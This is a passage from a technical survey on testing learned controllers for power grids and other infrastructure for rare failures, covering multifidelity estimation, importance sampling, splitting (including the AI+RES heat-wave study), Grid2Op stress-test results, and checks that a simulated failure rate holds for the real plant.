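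Such a sample can also correct the estimate. If F is again 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and F̂ is the surrogate's version of F, then

P = average of F̂ + average of (F − F̂)

The tester calculates the first average from millions of surrogate runs and the second from a smaller number of full runs. Methods that combine fast and slow models in this way are called multifidelity estimators. The result is right on average for any surrogate, because the second term removes any error in the first.

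Estimating P can still take many full runs because F and F̂ rarely differ. In the original example they differ in about one scenario in 10,000, so a tester who chooses full runs at random needs about 190,000 of them to estimate P to within 10%. That is less than half of what plain Monte Carlo needs, but too many for a slow simulator.

A better method is to recheck every scenario in the band and a small share of the others, and to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the tester rechecks 1% of the comfortable passes, about 10,000 runs per million scenarios, each failure found among them counts as 100. In the version with failures on both sides, the tester would find about two such cases on average. Finding even one would show that a second failure region exists, but there is about a 10% chance of finding none.

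*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) divides the possible scenarios into failure, safe, mixed and unexplored sets, and estimates a probability for each. The unexplored probability measures how much of the scenario space the test has not covered. If the failure set has a probability of 0.0002 and the unexplored set has a probability of 0.01, the result doesn't support a claim that the failure probability is 0.0002. With hundreds of uncertain demands and line states, though, a few thousand runs would probably leave most of the space unexplored.

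### Letting the surrogate steer

Multifidelity importance sampling uses the surrogate only to choose the proposal distribution, then runs the full simulator on every scenario drawn from it. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) describes earlier work of this kind, which built a surrogate step by step and used it to construct a nearly optimal proposal.

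In the example, the surrogate puts the threshold at 3.4 instead of the true 3.5, so the tester centres the proposal at 3.4. Estimating P to within 10% then takes 404 full runs, compared with 394 for a perfect surrogate. The error that made the surrogate's own count 45% too high therefore adds ten runs. The table also includes a much worse surrogate, which puts the threshold at 2.5.

| Role of the surrogate | Estimate if the surrogate error is 0.1 | Estimate if the surrogate error is 1.0 | Full runs, small / large error |
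|---|---|---|---|
| Counts alone | 1.45 times the true value | 27 times the true value | none |
| Counts, with rechecks within 0.2 of the threshold | correct | 15 times the true value | 530 / 7,300 per million scenarios |
| Steers only | correct on average | correct on average | 400 / 840 for 10% precision |

These figures exclude the runs needed to train the surrogate. They also apply only if the proposal extends well beyond the surrogate's failure region. If the surrogate's failure threshold were 3.6 and the tester drew only disturbances above 3.6, the sample would miss the real failures between 3.5 and 3.6, and the estimate would be 32% too low, the same error as in direct counting.

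Steering corrects a misplaced threshold, but a proposal distribution centred on 3.4 still misses the failures below −3.5. Drawing a tenth of the scenarios from the nominal distribution keeps every importance weight below 10, so no single run can dominate the estimate. But with 400 scenarios, that gives only 40 nominal draws, and the chance that any of them falls below −3.5 is less than 1%.

An efficiency certificate is a proof that this kind of omission cannot spoil the estimate. A method is efficient if the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only slowly as the failure becomes rarer. When the threshold in the original example moves from 3.5 to 4.5, the failure becomes 68 times rarer. The number of runs needed rises from 430,000 to 29 million with plain Monte Carlo, but only from about 400 to 510 with a proposal centred on the threshold.

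For normally distributed disturbances, the proof requires a list of dominating points, which are the locally most likely failures, chosen so that every other failure lies beyond at least one of them. The proposal needs a component centred on each. If there are failures on both sides, the dominating points are 3.5 and −3.5, and a tester who knows only 3.5 has no certificate.

A learned controller is a black box, so nobody can write down its dominating points. Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE for such systems and tried it on driving software. The method certifies an estimate of an upper limit on the failure probability, not the probability itself. It runs the system on a batch of scenarios and trains a neural network to separate failures from passes. It sets the network's cut-off cautiously, so that the region labelled as failing should contain all the real failures and some safe scenarios.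 Because the network has a known structure, an optimisation program can find all the dominating points of that region. Importance sampling then estimates the region's probability efficiently.

This method also counts failures directly with a surrogate, but its error goes in a known direction. The upper limit is valid only if the labelled region contains every failure. To ensure this, Arief and colleagues assume that a more severe disturbance never turns a failure into a pass, so every scenario milder than a known pass must be safe. The failures below −3.5 in the example break this assumption, and so do grids. Losing demand raises the voltage but relieves an overloaded line. A controller that switches only when a line exceeds 95% of its limit may handle a large disturbance better than a slightly smaller one. A grid tester would have to show that the assumption holds for the particular failure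 and controller before relying on the certificate.

### Splitting

Unlike importance sampling, splitting keeps the probabilities of the disturbances unchanged and changes which runs continue. The tester starts many runs of the full simulator, pauses them at set times, copies those that seem to be heading for failure, and ends some of the others. The copies then diverge because they receive different random disturbances.

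Suppose one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those fails, so the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. Under ideal conditions, estimating it to within 10% takes 2,700 runs in each of the three stages, compared with 100,000 complete runs for plain Monte Carlo. As in importance sampling, each surviving run has a weight, which here corrects for the copying.

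This method depends heavily on the score used to choose which runs to copy. A natural choice is how close the plant currently is to failure. This works when trouble builds up steadily, but it fails when the plant's present state is a poor guide to the next few days. A surrogate can provide a better score by forecasting how each run will end.

### The heat-wave experiment

The clearest demonstration comes from climate science. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the French grid operator RTE, combines splitting with a neural weather emulator in a method called AI+RES (RES stands for rare event sampling). The physics simulator is PlaSim, a simplified global climate model fast enough for the researchers to check the results by brute force. They trained the emulator on 100 simulated years from PlaSim.

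The event is an extremely hot week starting on 1 August, in France or in the American Midwest. The experiment runs as follows:

1. PlaSim starts 400 runs on 2 July from almost identical conditions. Tiny changes in air pressure make them drift apart.
2. Ten days before the target week, five days before it and on its first day, the emulator makes 100 forecasts for each run. The score is the average predicted temperature of the target week.
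3. The algorithm copies the runs with high scores and ends many of those with low ones. At the first selection, if the scores follow a normal distribution, a run two standard deviations above average receives about seven copies, while an average run has roughly a one in four chance of continuing.
4. PlaSim continues the surviving runs to the end of the target week. The temperatures come from PlaSim, and the weights turn them into probabilities.

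Lancelin and colleagues compared the results with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. They express rarity as a return period, the inverse of the probability per summer. The median of ten repetitions of AI+RES followed the reference curve from those runs up to its limit of 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years.

Estimates from standard splitting, which used the current temperature as its score, levelled off at return periods of about 100 years, wrongly suggesting that heat waves have an upper limit. Although these estimates are also right on average in theory, the method ended the runs that would have become the hottest, because a run can be cool five days before a heat wave. The same problem occurs in importance sampling when the proposal misses a failure region.

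The emulator was also wrong when used on its own. Lancelin and colleagues ran it 50,000 times, and both the average temperature and its spread were biased, which made the return periods wrong even for events that occur about once a decade. For France, its return-period curve crossed the correct one near 2,000 years, so a tester who checked only that point would have approved it. The same emulator still worked well as a guide for splitting, which needs it only to rank the runs, because an error such as being two degrees too warm everywhere doesn't change the ranking.

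### How much faster is it?

For events with a return period of 10,000 years, AI+RES produced more than 100 times as many examples as the same number of ordinary runs. Lancelin and colleagues also measured how many ordinary runs would give an equally precise probability. By this measure, the speed-up exceeded 100 for the Midwest, but for France it peaked at 25 near a return period of 2,500 years and fell to 10 for the rarest events. They attribute the fall mainly to difficulty measuring the variance from ten repetitions. They also suspect that France is harder to forecast because soil moisture matters more there, and the emulator doesn't receive it as an input.

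An estimate can be imprecise even with a large speed-up. At a speed-up of 100, one set of 400 runs is equivalent to 40,000 ordinary runs, which would contain only four 10,000-year events on average, so the relative error is about 50%. At the French speed-up of 10, it is about 160%. The close match with the reference is for the median of ten sets, or 4,000 runs in total, and the reference itself contains only about five events that rare.

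The speed-ups also leave out the time spent on forecasts. Lancelin and colleagues argue that this time is negligible when the climate model is slow to run, but PlaSim is fast, and their emulator on one graphics processor was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim on 64 processor cores. The three rounds of forecasts cover about 1.4 million simulated days, compared with 14,800 for the PlaSim runs. On these figures, the forecasts take about ten times as long as the PlaSim runs. Including them reduces the speed-up of 100 to about 9 and eliminates the French speed-up of 10.

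The same arithmetic applies to a grid. If the tester makes 100 forecasts per run, the surrogate has to be far more than 100 times as fast as the simulator for the forecasts to add little computing time. GENCO is only 28 to 29 times as fast as a conventional solver on large grids, so the tester would have to make fewer forecasts or use a much slower simulator, such as an EMT program.

The return periods also depend on the starting state, because all runs for a region begin from the same one on 2 July. For France, Lancelin and colleagues chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. A 10,000-year event there is therefore one that occurs once in 10,000 summers that start from that state. They suggest starting the runs in spring, so that the initial state no longer matters by August. They also say they did not examine how well PlaSim's extremes match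 those of the real climate.

The experiment contains no power grid or controller. To use splitting in a closed-loop test, the tester would have to copy the complete state of each run, including relay timers, counts of recent voltage dips and any memory inside the controller. The surrogate's forecasts would also have to include the controller's future actions. Splitting would suit failures that develop over hours, such as when a heat wave gradually loads the lines while the controller uses up its switching options. It would help little with failures that occur within seconds of a lightning strike, because before the strike no run looks more likely to fail than another. For those failures, the tester would do better to use importance sampling, which makes the fault more likely in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change.

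## What have stress tests of learned infrastructure controllers found?

Many published tests of learned grid controllers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that is also used in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. A scenario sets demand, renewable output and planned maintenance for a week or a month, in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller reads the grid's state and may switch a line, rearrange a substation or change generator output. Grid2Op then solves the AC power flow and returns the new state, so the test runs in closed loop.

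*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules it uses in place of protection equipment. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects, and a run ends in failure when the grid can't meet demand or splits into islands. On some grids, a program called the opponent also disconnects lines without warning, to imitate the effects of extreme weather. These rules can produce a cascade of overloads that builds up over minutes, but not fast events such as the 2024 data-centre disconnection.

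### Failure is common on larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of RTE and two other grid operators, trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms to keep a grid running for a month and scored them by the fraction of the month the grid survived. They also tried adding simple rules based on operators' practice. Under one rule, the controller makes no changes while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under another, it restores the original switch positions once the danger has passed.

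| Grid | Disturbances | Best score, RL alone | Best score, RL with operators' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations | Maintenance, opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | Maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Maintenance, opponent | 0.07 | 0.28 |

On the three larger grids, even the best controllers lasted only six to nine days on average. Of the two grids with 118 substations, the one with the opponent had the higher best score, so the opponent can't be the whole explanation, although the grids also differ in other ways. Marchesini and colleagues calculated the scores from the end of training, not from separate test scenarios. They also limited training to 48 hours, so longer training might have improved the results.

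Testing a controller this weak doesn't require importance sampling or splitting, because a few dozen ordinary runs will produce plenty of failures. Those methods become useful only for a controller like the best one on the 14-substation grid.

### How the controllers fail

Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, collected 39,635 failures of three agents on a contest grid with 118 substations. They ran each agent ten times on each of 1,662 week-long scenarios, with different random events each time. The scenarios use the electricity mix expected for 2050, with only 3% from fossil fuels, and include an opponent that can attack any of 23 lines.

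The baseline agent never acts. Another uses a learned policy to rearrange substations when a line reaches 95% of its capacity. The third also searches for a better overall grid layout once a line reaches 85%. Based on the failure counts over 16,620 runs per agent, the baseline failed in 99% of runs and the two learned agents in 70% and 69%. The scenarios came from the contest's training set, so the learned agents may have failed in weeks they had trained on.

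For each failure, Lehna and colleagues compared the grid just before the run ended with the grid at the start. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into five groups in which the grid had changed in similar ways.

| Main change just before failure | No action | Learned switching | Learned switching with layout search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations rearranged | 1,573 | 7,191 | 6,676 |
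| Lines disconnected | 9,225 | 1,360 | 1,424 |
| Lower demand in parts of the grid | 4,345 | 2,239 | 2,508 |
| Much higher flow on lines | 1,153 | 784 | 752 |
| Much higher generator output | 178 | 121 | 106 |
| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

The learned agents had far fewer failures with disconnected lines and over four times as many with rearranged substations. This doesn't establish that their switching caused the failures. Runs in the rearranged group lasted longest, with a median of 496 steps (1.7 days), which gave the agents more time to rearrange substations. The group also contains 1,573 failures of the agent that never acts. A tester would have to rerun the same scenarios from the original layout to find out whether the switching caused the failures.

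The survival times also show that short tests can miss failures. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests a learned controller on a 59-line Grid2Op grid but ends every run after 200 steps, or about 17 hours. On the 118-substation grid, the same limit would have missed more than half of the failures in the largest group.

Attacks on a single line caused 4,057 of the failures, a tenth of the total. Losing that line leaves a group of substations with only one local generator. Real operators can cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but the simulator doesn't let the agent reduce demand, so the neighbouring lines overload and a cascade follows in fewer than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the test grid. No agent could have saved the grid after the attack, so counting these failures against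 the controller overstates its weaknesses.

Lehna and colleagues also trained five models to predict failures from the state of the grid. The best was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. It classified whether the grid would survive or would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes with 82% accuracy. When it only distinguished survival from failure, its accuracy was 87%, both on the test data and on 6,036 cases from the contest's separate validation set. Its warnings were least reliable 25 minutes before a failure, when it still gave survival an average probability of 38%.

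Half of the cases in the data were survivals and half were failures, so the accuracy doesn't show what share of alarms would be correct when failures are rarer. Suppose the model correctly predicts 87% of survivals and 87% of failures, and only one stressed state in 100 leads to failure. Among 10,000 stressed states, it would raise 87 correct alarms and 1,287 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be correct. A tester could still use the predictions to select runs for splitting, because a false alarm there wastes some computing time but doesn't bias the estimate.

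### Starting with several lines out

The contest scenarios use random outages. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead tested an agent on every combination of one to five initial outages. Their agent has one policy for ordinary conditions and another that takes over when a line's loading exceeds a threshold. The small test grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, giving 190 pairs of lines and 1,140 triples. Peter and Korkali raised demand by 25% and added an opponent that attacks at every step and targets heavily loaded lines first.

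| Lines out at the start | Score with the agent | Score with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 4 | 99.13 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

A higher score means the grid held out better. The agent clearly outperformed doing nothing, and its advantage grew with the number of outages. But its own score was lowest with one line out, which is surprising because a grid that has lost more lines should be harder to save. One possible reason is that the agent can quickly reconnect the lines, which would make the initial outages less severe than they appear. Peter and Korkali attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to adjust to the outages, but this doesn't explain why the score was lower with only one line out.

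The test compared the agent only with having no agent. Peter and Korkali cite earlier work in which an improved rule-based agent performed about as well as RL agents, so a rule-based agent would have been a more informative baseline. The test covers every combination of up to five lines but gives them all equal weight, so it doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in operation.

### Routine and stressed scores

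*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same controllers under routine and stressed conditions. Its transmission task uses a 118-node grid and British demand data. Every half hour for a day, the controller decides which of 54 generators should run and how much each should produce. The simulator uses DC power flow, so it can detect overloaded lines but not voltage problems.

One controller was trained only to minimise cost. A second was also penalised for overloaded lines and insufficient reserves, and the training program adjusted these penalties in response to violations. Both were then tested on days held back from training, and again with either line ratings cut to 85% or demand raised by 15%.

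| Test condition | Overload rate, cost only | Overload rate, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 36% | 6% |
| Line ratings cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The penalties made the controller much safer, but its operating cost was £3.50 million a day, compared with £1.58 million for the cost-only controller. A simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million. Adding constraints did not help the RL agent on Marchesini and colleagues' 14-substation grid, where it performed poorly and its overloads became worse.

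Stress also affected the two controllers differently. With lower line ratings, the overload rate rose by about a third for the cost-only controller but nearly tripled for the one with penalties. The latter's routine score of 6% is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it would deteriorate. Pan and colleagues did not search for the worst conditions or estimate how likely their two stress conditions are, so none of these rates is a yearly failure probability.

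The controller with penalties had no reserve shortfalls in any of the three conditions. Pan and colleagues trained five copies of each controller and tested each copy on at most 50 days per condition. Even if all 250 days were independent, the absence of shortfalls would show only that the probability of one is below about 1.2% per day.

They could have run many more. Their simulator runs the physics entirely on a graphics processor. With 4,096 simulations in parallel, it computes about 54,000 steps a second on the transmission task. At that rate, 100,000 simulated days would take about a minute and a half, excluding the controller's computing time. Plain Monte Carlo could then estimate a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10% without a neural surrogate. Speed is no longer the main obstacle for failures that DC power flow can represent. A tester still needs a realistic distribution of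 scenarios, and a slower simulator for the failures that DC power flow leaves out.

### Several operators with AI

Each of these tests has a single controller. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines what happens when many operators on one grid use AI. The study is exploratory and has not been formally peer reviewed.

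The paper adapts an existing game-theory model in which some players generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each player wants to maximise its own payoff, but all players lose when supply and demand don't match. At each step, the model picks one player at random and lets it change its output or demand. The player chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the payoff and T determines how strongly the player favours the best option. Poor choices are unlikely but possible.

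Players with AI can choose from their whole range of actions, while those without it can choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues increased the number of AI players from one to twelve in each of the two groups and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level. With three in each group, total welfare quickly reached its highest level, near zero on the model's scale, and stayed fairly stable. With more AI players, welfare rose faster but later fell towards a much worse state in more simulations. In the original version of the model, welfare in that state was about −4.5 million, and no simulation recovered from it.

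Tapia and colleagues attribute the declines to occasional bad choices. A player with a wide range of actions can make a large mistake that the next players may be unable to correct, while a player limited to small changes can make only small mistakes. They also modelled AI as faster decisions, more reliable communication and better selection among the available options, none of which caused a similar decline.

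The experiment includes no trained controller, and the model has no overloaded lines or cascades. Its "AI" players differ from the others only in having a wider choice of actions. Every player in the original model had that wider choice, so adding AI players brings the simulation closer to the original, which showed the same decline. The decline therefore depends on how Tapia and colleagues represented people without AI. They also could not fully reproduce the original model's published results.

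RAND's popular article describes the experiment as simulations of a working power grid and reports that operators without AI struggled to understand the AI operators' moves. The working paper doesn't model whether operators understand each other's moves, and it suggests that the operators without AI helped keep the system stable. It also supports the hypothesis that limiting how far a controller can move the plant in one step may make its mistakes easier to correct. Testing this would require running several learned controllers on one physical grid model.

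### Cooling, water and gas

Pan and colleagues' benchmark includes a data centre with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. A learned controller schedules computing jobs, cooling and power every five minutes, and the simulator counts an overheated server area as a safety violation. They describe one representative day, which is a demonstration rather than a stress test. The controller served the computing load at every step that day and charged the battery when electricity was cheap.

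The published accounts of Phaidra's cooling agent, the Fadhili gas plant and the water-network controllers don't give a failure rate either.

### Crash rates for automated vehicles

Researchers testing automated vehicles have estimated how often a vehicle would crash, as well as finding situations in which it does. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to challenge the vehicle under test. They started from a model, based on recorded data, of how likely each manoeuvre is in ordinary driving. The trained traffic makes dangerous manoeuvres more often, so they used importance weights to convert the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

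Ordinary RL learns poorly here because driving is almost always uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful states from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from moments that could affect safety. They then drove a real automated vehicle on test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

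A grid tester could use the same training method, replacing the other cars with faults and changes in demand. The distribution of scenarios would be harder to obtain, because recorded traffic contains many ordinary manoeuvres from which to estimate probabilities, while the fault durations in the grid studies were mostly assumptions. Testers can also drive a car on a closed track with simulated traffic, which isn't possible with a national grid. The vehicle result is evidence that testing with an adversary can still give a valid failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the same speed-up is possible on a grid.

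### Has anyone run the whole process?

A brief literature search, mainly on power grids, found no study that tests a learned infrastructure controller on a hybrid simulator with a generator of rare failures. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover cooling, water, rail or gas. Companies may also have run such tests without publishing them. The published studies contain different parts of the process:

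| Study | Learned controller in closed loop | Surrogate in the simulator | Source of scenarios | Probability of failure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | Yes | No | Synthetic months, with random outages on some grids | No |
| Lehna and colleagues | Yes | No | Contest weeks with an opponent | No |
| Peter and Korkali | Yes | No | Every set of one to five outages, with an opponent | No |
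| Pan and colleagues | Yes | No | Held-back days and two fixed stress conditions | No |
| Almada and colleagues | No | Yes | Importance sampling | Only once a fault has occurred |
| Feng and colleagues (vehicles) | Yes | No | Trained traffic with importance weights | Yes, as a crash rate |

Some researchers have used neural surrogates to train learned controllers rather than test them. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained on a physics-informed surrogate reached a similar score to one trained on the original simulator, in much less time. Agents trained on the other surrogates it compared did not learn a good policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) uses a similar approach, with separate networks for the generators, the batteries and the balance of the whole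 grid.

The 2025 paper also claims that its surrogate's physical knowledge lets users change demand and generation drastically without retraining or losing the guarantees of accuracy and safety. Jolotia and Pareek found that a different surrogate became far less accurate beyond its training range, which is a reason to check such a claim for each surrogate.

Among studies that sample rare failures without a learned controller, the one by Almada and colleagues comes closest to a combined test. It uses importance sampling on a fast model that takes about 0.19 seconds to compute each run. A learned controller couldn't simply be added, because each run simulates only ten seconds and a switching controller that acts every five minutes would usually make no decision in that time. A combined test would also have to simulate the hours before the fault.

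## Does a result in simulation hold for the real plant?

A failure probability computed with a surrogate describes the surrogate. To apply it to the plant, the tester has to allow for two further disagreements, one between the surrogate and the full physics simulator, the other between that simulator and the plant:

P(plant fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + P(surrogate passes, full physics fails) + P(full physics passes, plant fails)

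Every scenario in which the plant fails falls under at least one of these terms, so their sum is an upper limit on the plant's probability of failure. The methods for rare failures estimate the first term, and more computation can narrow the second. The third depends on measurements of the plant. If the first two terms are each one in a million but the tester can only show that the third is below 1%, the upper limit is about 1%.

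### False failures and missed failures

A false failure occurs in the simulation but would not occur in the real plant. For example, in *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024), a search agent exploited a numerical instability in the simulation.

Numerical instability is easy to produce. For example, a disturbance x might die out according to dx/dt = −250x, with time in seconds. The simplest numerical method multiplies x by 1 − 250Δt at each step. With steps of 10 milliseconds the factor is −1.5, so a disturbance that would really vanish within about 20 milliseconds instead changes sign and grows by half at every step. With steps of 5 milliseconds the factor is −0.25 and the disturbance dies out, as it should. A search program selects for whatever raises its score, so it will find such artefacts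 more often than random sampling does.

Numerical methods can also cause missed failures, which are failures that don't show up in the simulator. Some solvers use backward Euler because it remains stable with long steps, but it also damps oscillations that have little or no damping in reality. Suppose a voltage oscillation of 5 cycles per second grows by about 10% every second on the real grid. With backward Euler and steps of 5 milliseconds, the simulated oscillation shrinks by 90% in the first second, so the run passes.

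Shorter steps would correct both examples, but not errors in the model itself. Some of the cascades that Lehna and colleagues recorded may be false failures, because real operators could have stopped them by cutting off customers. Gaps in the model can also hide failures. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW (77%) would behave in a disturbance. A controller that passes every test on such a model may still face a sudden loss of demand that none of the tests included.

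False failures waste engineers' time, and retraining the controller to avoid them may make it avoid safe and useful operating states. Missed failures are worse because they lower the estimated risk and leave no failing run to inspect.

### Rechecking the passes

A tester can rerun every failure in full physics, but there are too many passes to rerun them all. Any missed failures are among those passes.

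Suppose a surrogate runs a million scenarios drawn from the nominal distribution and predicts 50 failures, all of which recur in full physics. That is 1 in 20,000, half the target rate of 1 in 10,000. The tester then reruns 300 randomly chosen passes in full physics, and none fails. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of the passes are really failures. The surrogate could therefore have missed up to about 10,000 failures among the million scenarios, compared with the 50 it found.

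| Randomly chosen passes rerun, with no failure | Upper limit on the missed-failure rate (95% confidence) | Computing time at 5 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 104 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2.9 years |

Even 30,000 clean reruns are not enough, because the 50 confirmed failures already account for half of the allowed failure rate. The rate of missed failures therefore has to be below 1 in 20,000, and showing that takes 60,000 clean reruns.

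Targeted rechecks find missed failures much faster than random ones. The tester flags the passes where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong, such as those with a small limit-state margin, a voltage close to a relay's threshold, or a grid configuration absent from the training data. Suppose 100 of the million scenarios are missed failures, and 80 of these are among the 10,000 passes the tester flags. Rerunning 300 randomly chosen flagged passes then has a 91% chance of finding at least one missed failure, compared with 3% for 300 chosen at random from all passes.

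Showing that missed failures are rare is harder. If 300 flagged passes are rerun and none fails, the missed-failure rate in that group is below 1%. The group holds 1% of all passes, so its missed failures make up at most 1 in 10,000 of all passes. But the other 99% of passes need separate evidence, and 300 reruns without a failure there only show that the overall rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to around 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of reruns, or an argument that the unflagged passes are correct without rerunning them. The error bound of Ellinas and colleagues could provide that argument for short runs in which no relay or switch comes close to acting.

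The tester should set the flagging rules before seeing any results. If a recheck uncovers a missed failure, the developer will probably add it to the surrogate's training data. The tester then needs a new random sample, because the earlier reruns tested the surrogate as it was before retraining.

### From full physics to the live plant

A tester who finds a failure in a surrogate has to rerun it on the full simulator in closed loop, with the controller choosing each action from the full simulator's measurements. Replaying the actions recorded in the surrogate run shows only whether those actions would have been good enough, and the controller may choose differently when it reads slightly different voltages. Running both versions helps with diagnosis. If the plant fails in closed loop but does not fail with the recorded actions, the controller is reacting badly to a small change in its measurements.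 Repeating a failure with half the time step, or with another solver, exposes most numerical artefacts.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the model with real equipment. The tester connects the controller's own computer, a relay or an inverter's control board to a simulated grid, which sends it voltages and receives its responses. Engineers used this method to confirm the fix for the inverters in the Odessa event. Such a test can reveal communication delays, an outdated software version or a relay setting that differs from the documents, but every device that isn't on the bench is still simulated.

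Real equipment also can't run faster than real time. On one bench, 100,000 ten-second runs take 11.6 days, which is practical, but 300 simulated days take ten months. The simulator also has to run in real time. The EMT code that took half a minute per simulated second on a 240-node grid would have to run 30 times as fast, or the tester would have to simplify the grid.

Recorded disturbances provide measurements of the whole plant, but only under the actions that the old controller or the operators took. They can't show how the plant would have responded to different actions. The tester can first rerun the event in the simulator with the original actions and compare the result with the measurements. If they agree well enough, the learned controller takes over in the same simulated event.

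The American engineering society ASME defines "well enough" in V&V 20, its standard for validating simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is E = S − D. Its uncertainty combines the errors of the numerical method, of the inputs and of the measurement:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model's error is then probably between E − 2u and E + 2u. Suppose a cooling simulator gives a peak coolant temperature of 34.0°C where the sensor recorded 32.8°C, and the three uncertainties are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3°C. Then E is 1.2°C and u is 0.59°C, so the simulated temperature is probably between 0 and 2.4°C too high because of error in the model. Even if the simulated and measured temperatures had matched exactly, the model could still be wrong by up to about 1.2°C in either direction. The standard covers only the conditions of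 the measurement and leaves extrapolation to engineering judgement, so it gives little help with rare failures, where most of the difficulty is in extrapolating.

Recordings are also scarce. Even if a utility has 60 usable recordings and the plant never failed in an event where the simulator predicted success, the simulator could still miss failures in about 5% of disturbances. At five disturbances a year, that would be one missed failure every four years, far more often than a target of 1 in 10,000 per day allows. Real disturbances have repeatedly revealed equipment behaviour that models left out.

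In shadow mode, the controller runs alongside the operators, receiving live measurements and proposing actions that nobody carries out. This tests whether it can handle missing sensors and corrupted data, and how often engineers would reject its advice. Because its proposals don't affect the plant, this is an open-loop test that covers only the states the operators bring about. A year without a dangerous proposal puts an upper limit of about 0.8% on the share of days with one.

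When a controller advises operators, their reactions are part of the system under test. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a plan by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services to try AI tools for grid operators on different scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms distract operators and that reliance on AI can erode the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Both effects could take months to appear, so a short trial with operators might miss them.

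### Limited deployment and the fallback

The last check gives the controller authority over a small part of the plant, with a conventional controller ready to take over. The Fadhili gas plant extended its agents' control gradually in this way. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the software company MSBAI, describes a general version of this arrangement called the Simplex architecture. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to a simpler, verified controller whenever the plant approaches the edge of its safe range.

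A fallback reduces the number of trials a tester needs. Suppose the learned controller brings the plant to the point where the fallback takes over on at most 1 day in 100, and the fallback fails in at most 1 in 100 takeovers. The combined failure probability is then at most 1 in 10,000 per day. Showing that each 1% limit holds takes about 300 trials without a failure, so the tester needs about 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to show the combined limit directly.

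This saves almost no time on the live plant. If takeovers happen once in 100 days, it takes 30,000 days to reach 300, the same 82 years as before. Simulation is faster because the tester can start each run at the edge of the safe range. At five minutes per run, 300 takeovers take 25 hours in a full EMT simulation, without a surrogate. The starting states again have to be ones that the learned controller would actually produce.

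Multiplying the two figures is also valid only if the second includes failures with a common cause. A storm that pushes the plant close to its limits may also knock out the measurements that the fallback needs. The decision module might switch to the fallback too late or fail to detect the danger. A fallback that works in five-minute steps would also have been too slow for the Iberian blackout.

Success in a limited deployment is mostly evidence of how a controller performs in ordinary operation. That evidence can also go out of date. CISA lists model drift among the risks of AI in industrial control and notes that changes to the production process can affect a model's performance. For example, a test run before a new data centre connected to the grid doesn't show how the controller performs with that added load.

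### What standards and authorities ask for

None of the main standards and laws that might apply sets a binding rule for how much simulation is enough for a learned infrastructure controller. The most detailed requirements for simulation evidence come from spaceflight. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first developed partly in response to findings on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, contains 43 requirements. They cover what a team has to do and report, and leave the methods to each discipline. Under the standard, how critical a model is depends on the consequences of the decision and the model's influence on it. The standard is binding only where a NASA programme or contract adopts it, so a utility would be following it by choice.

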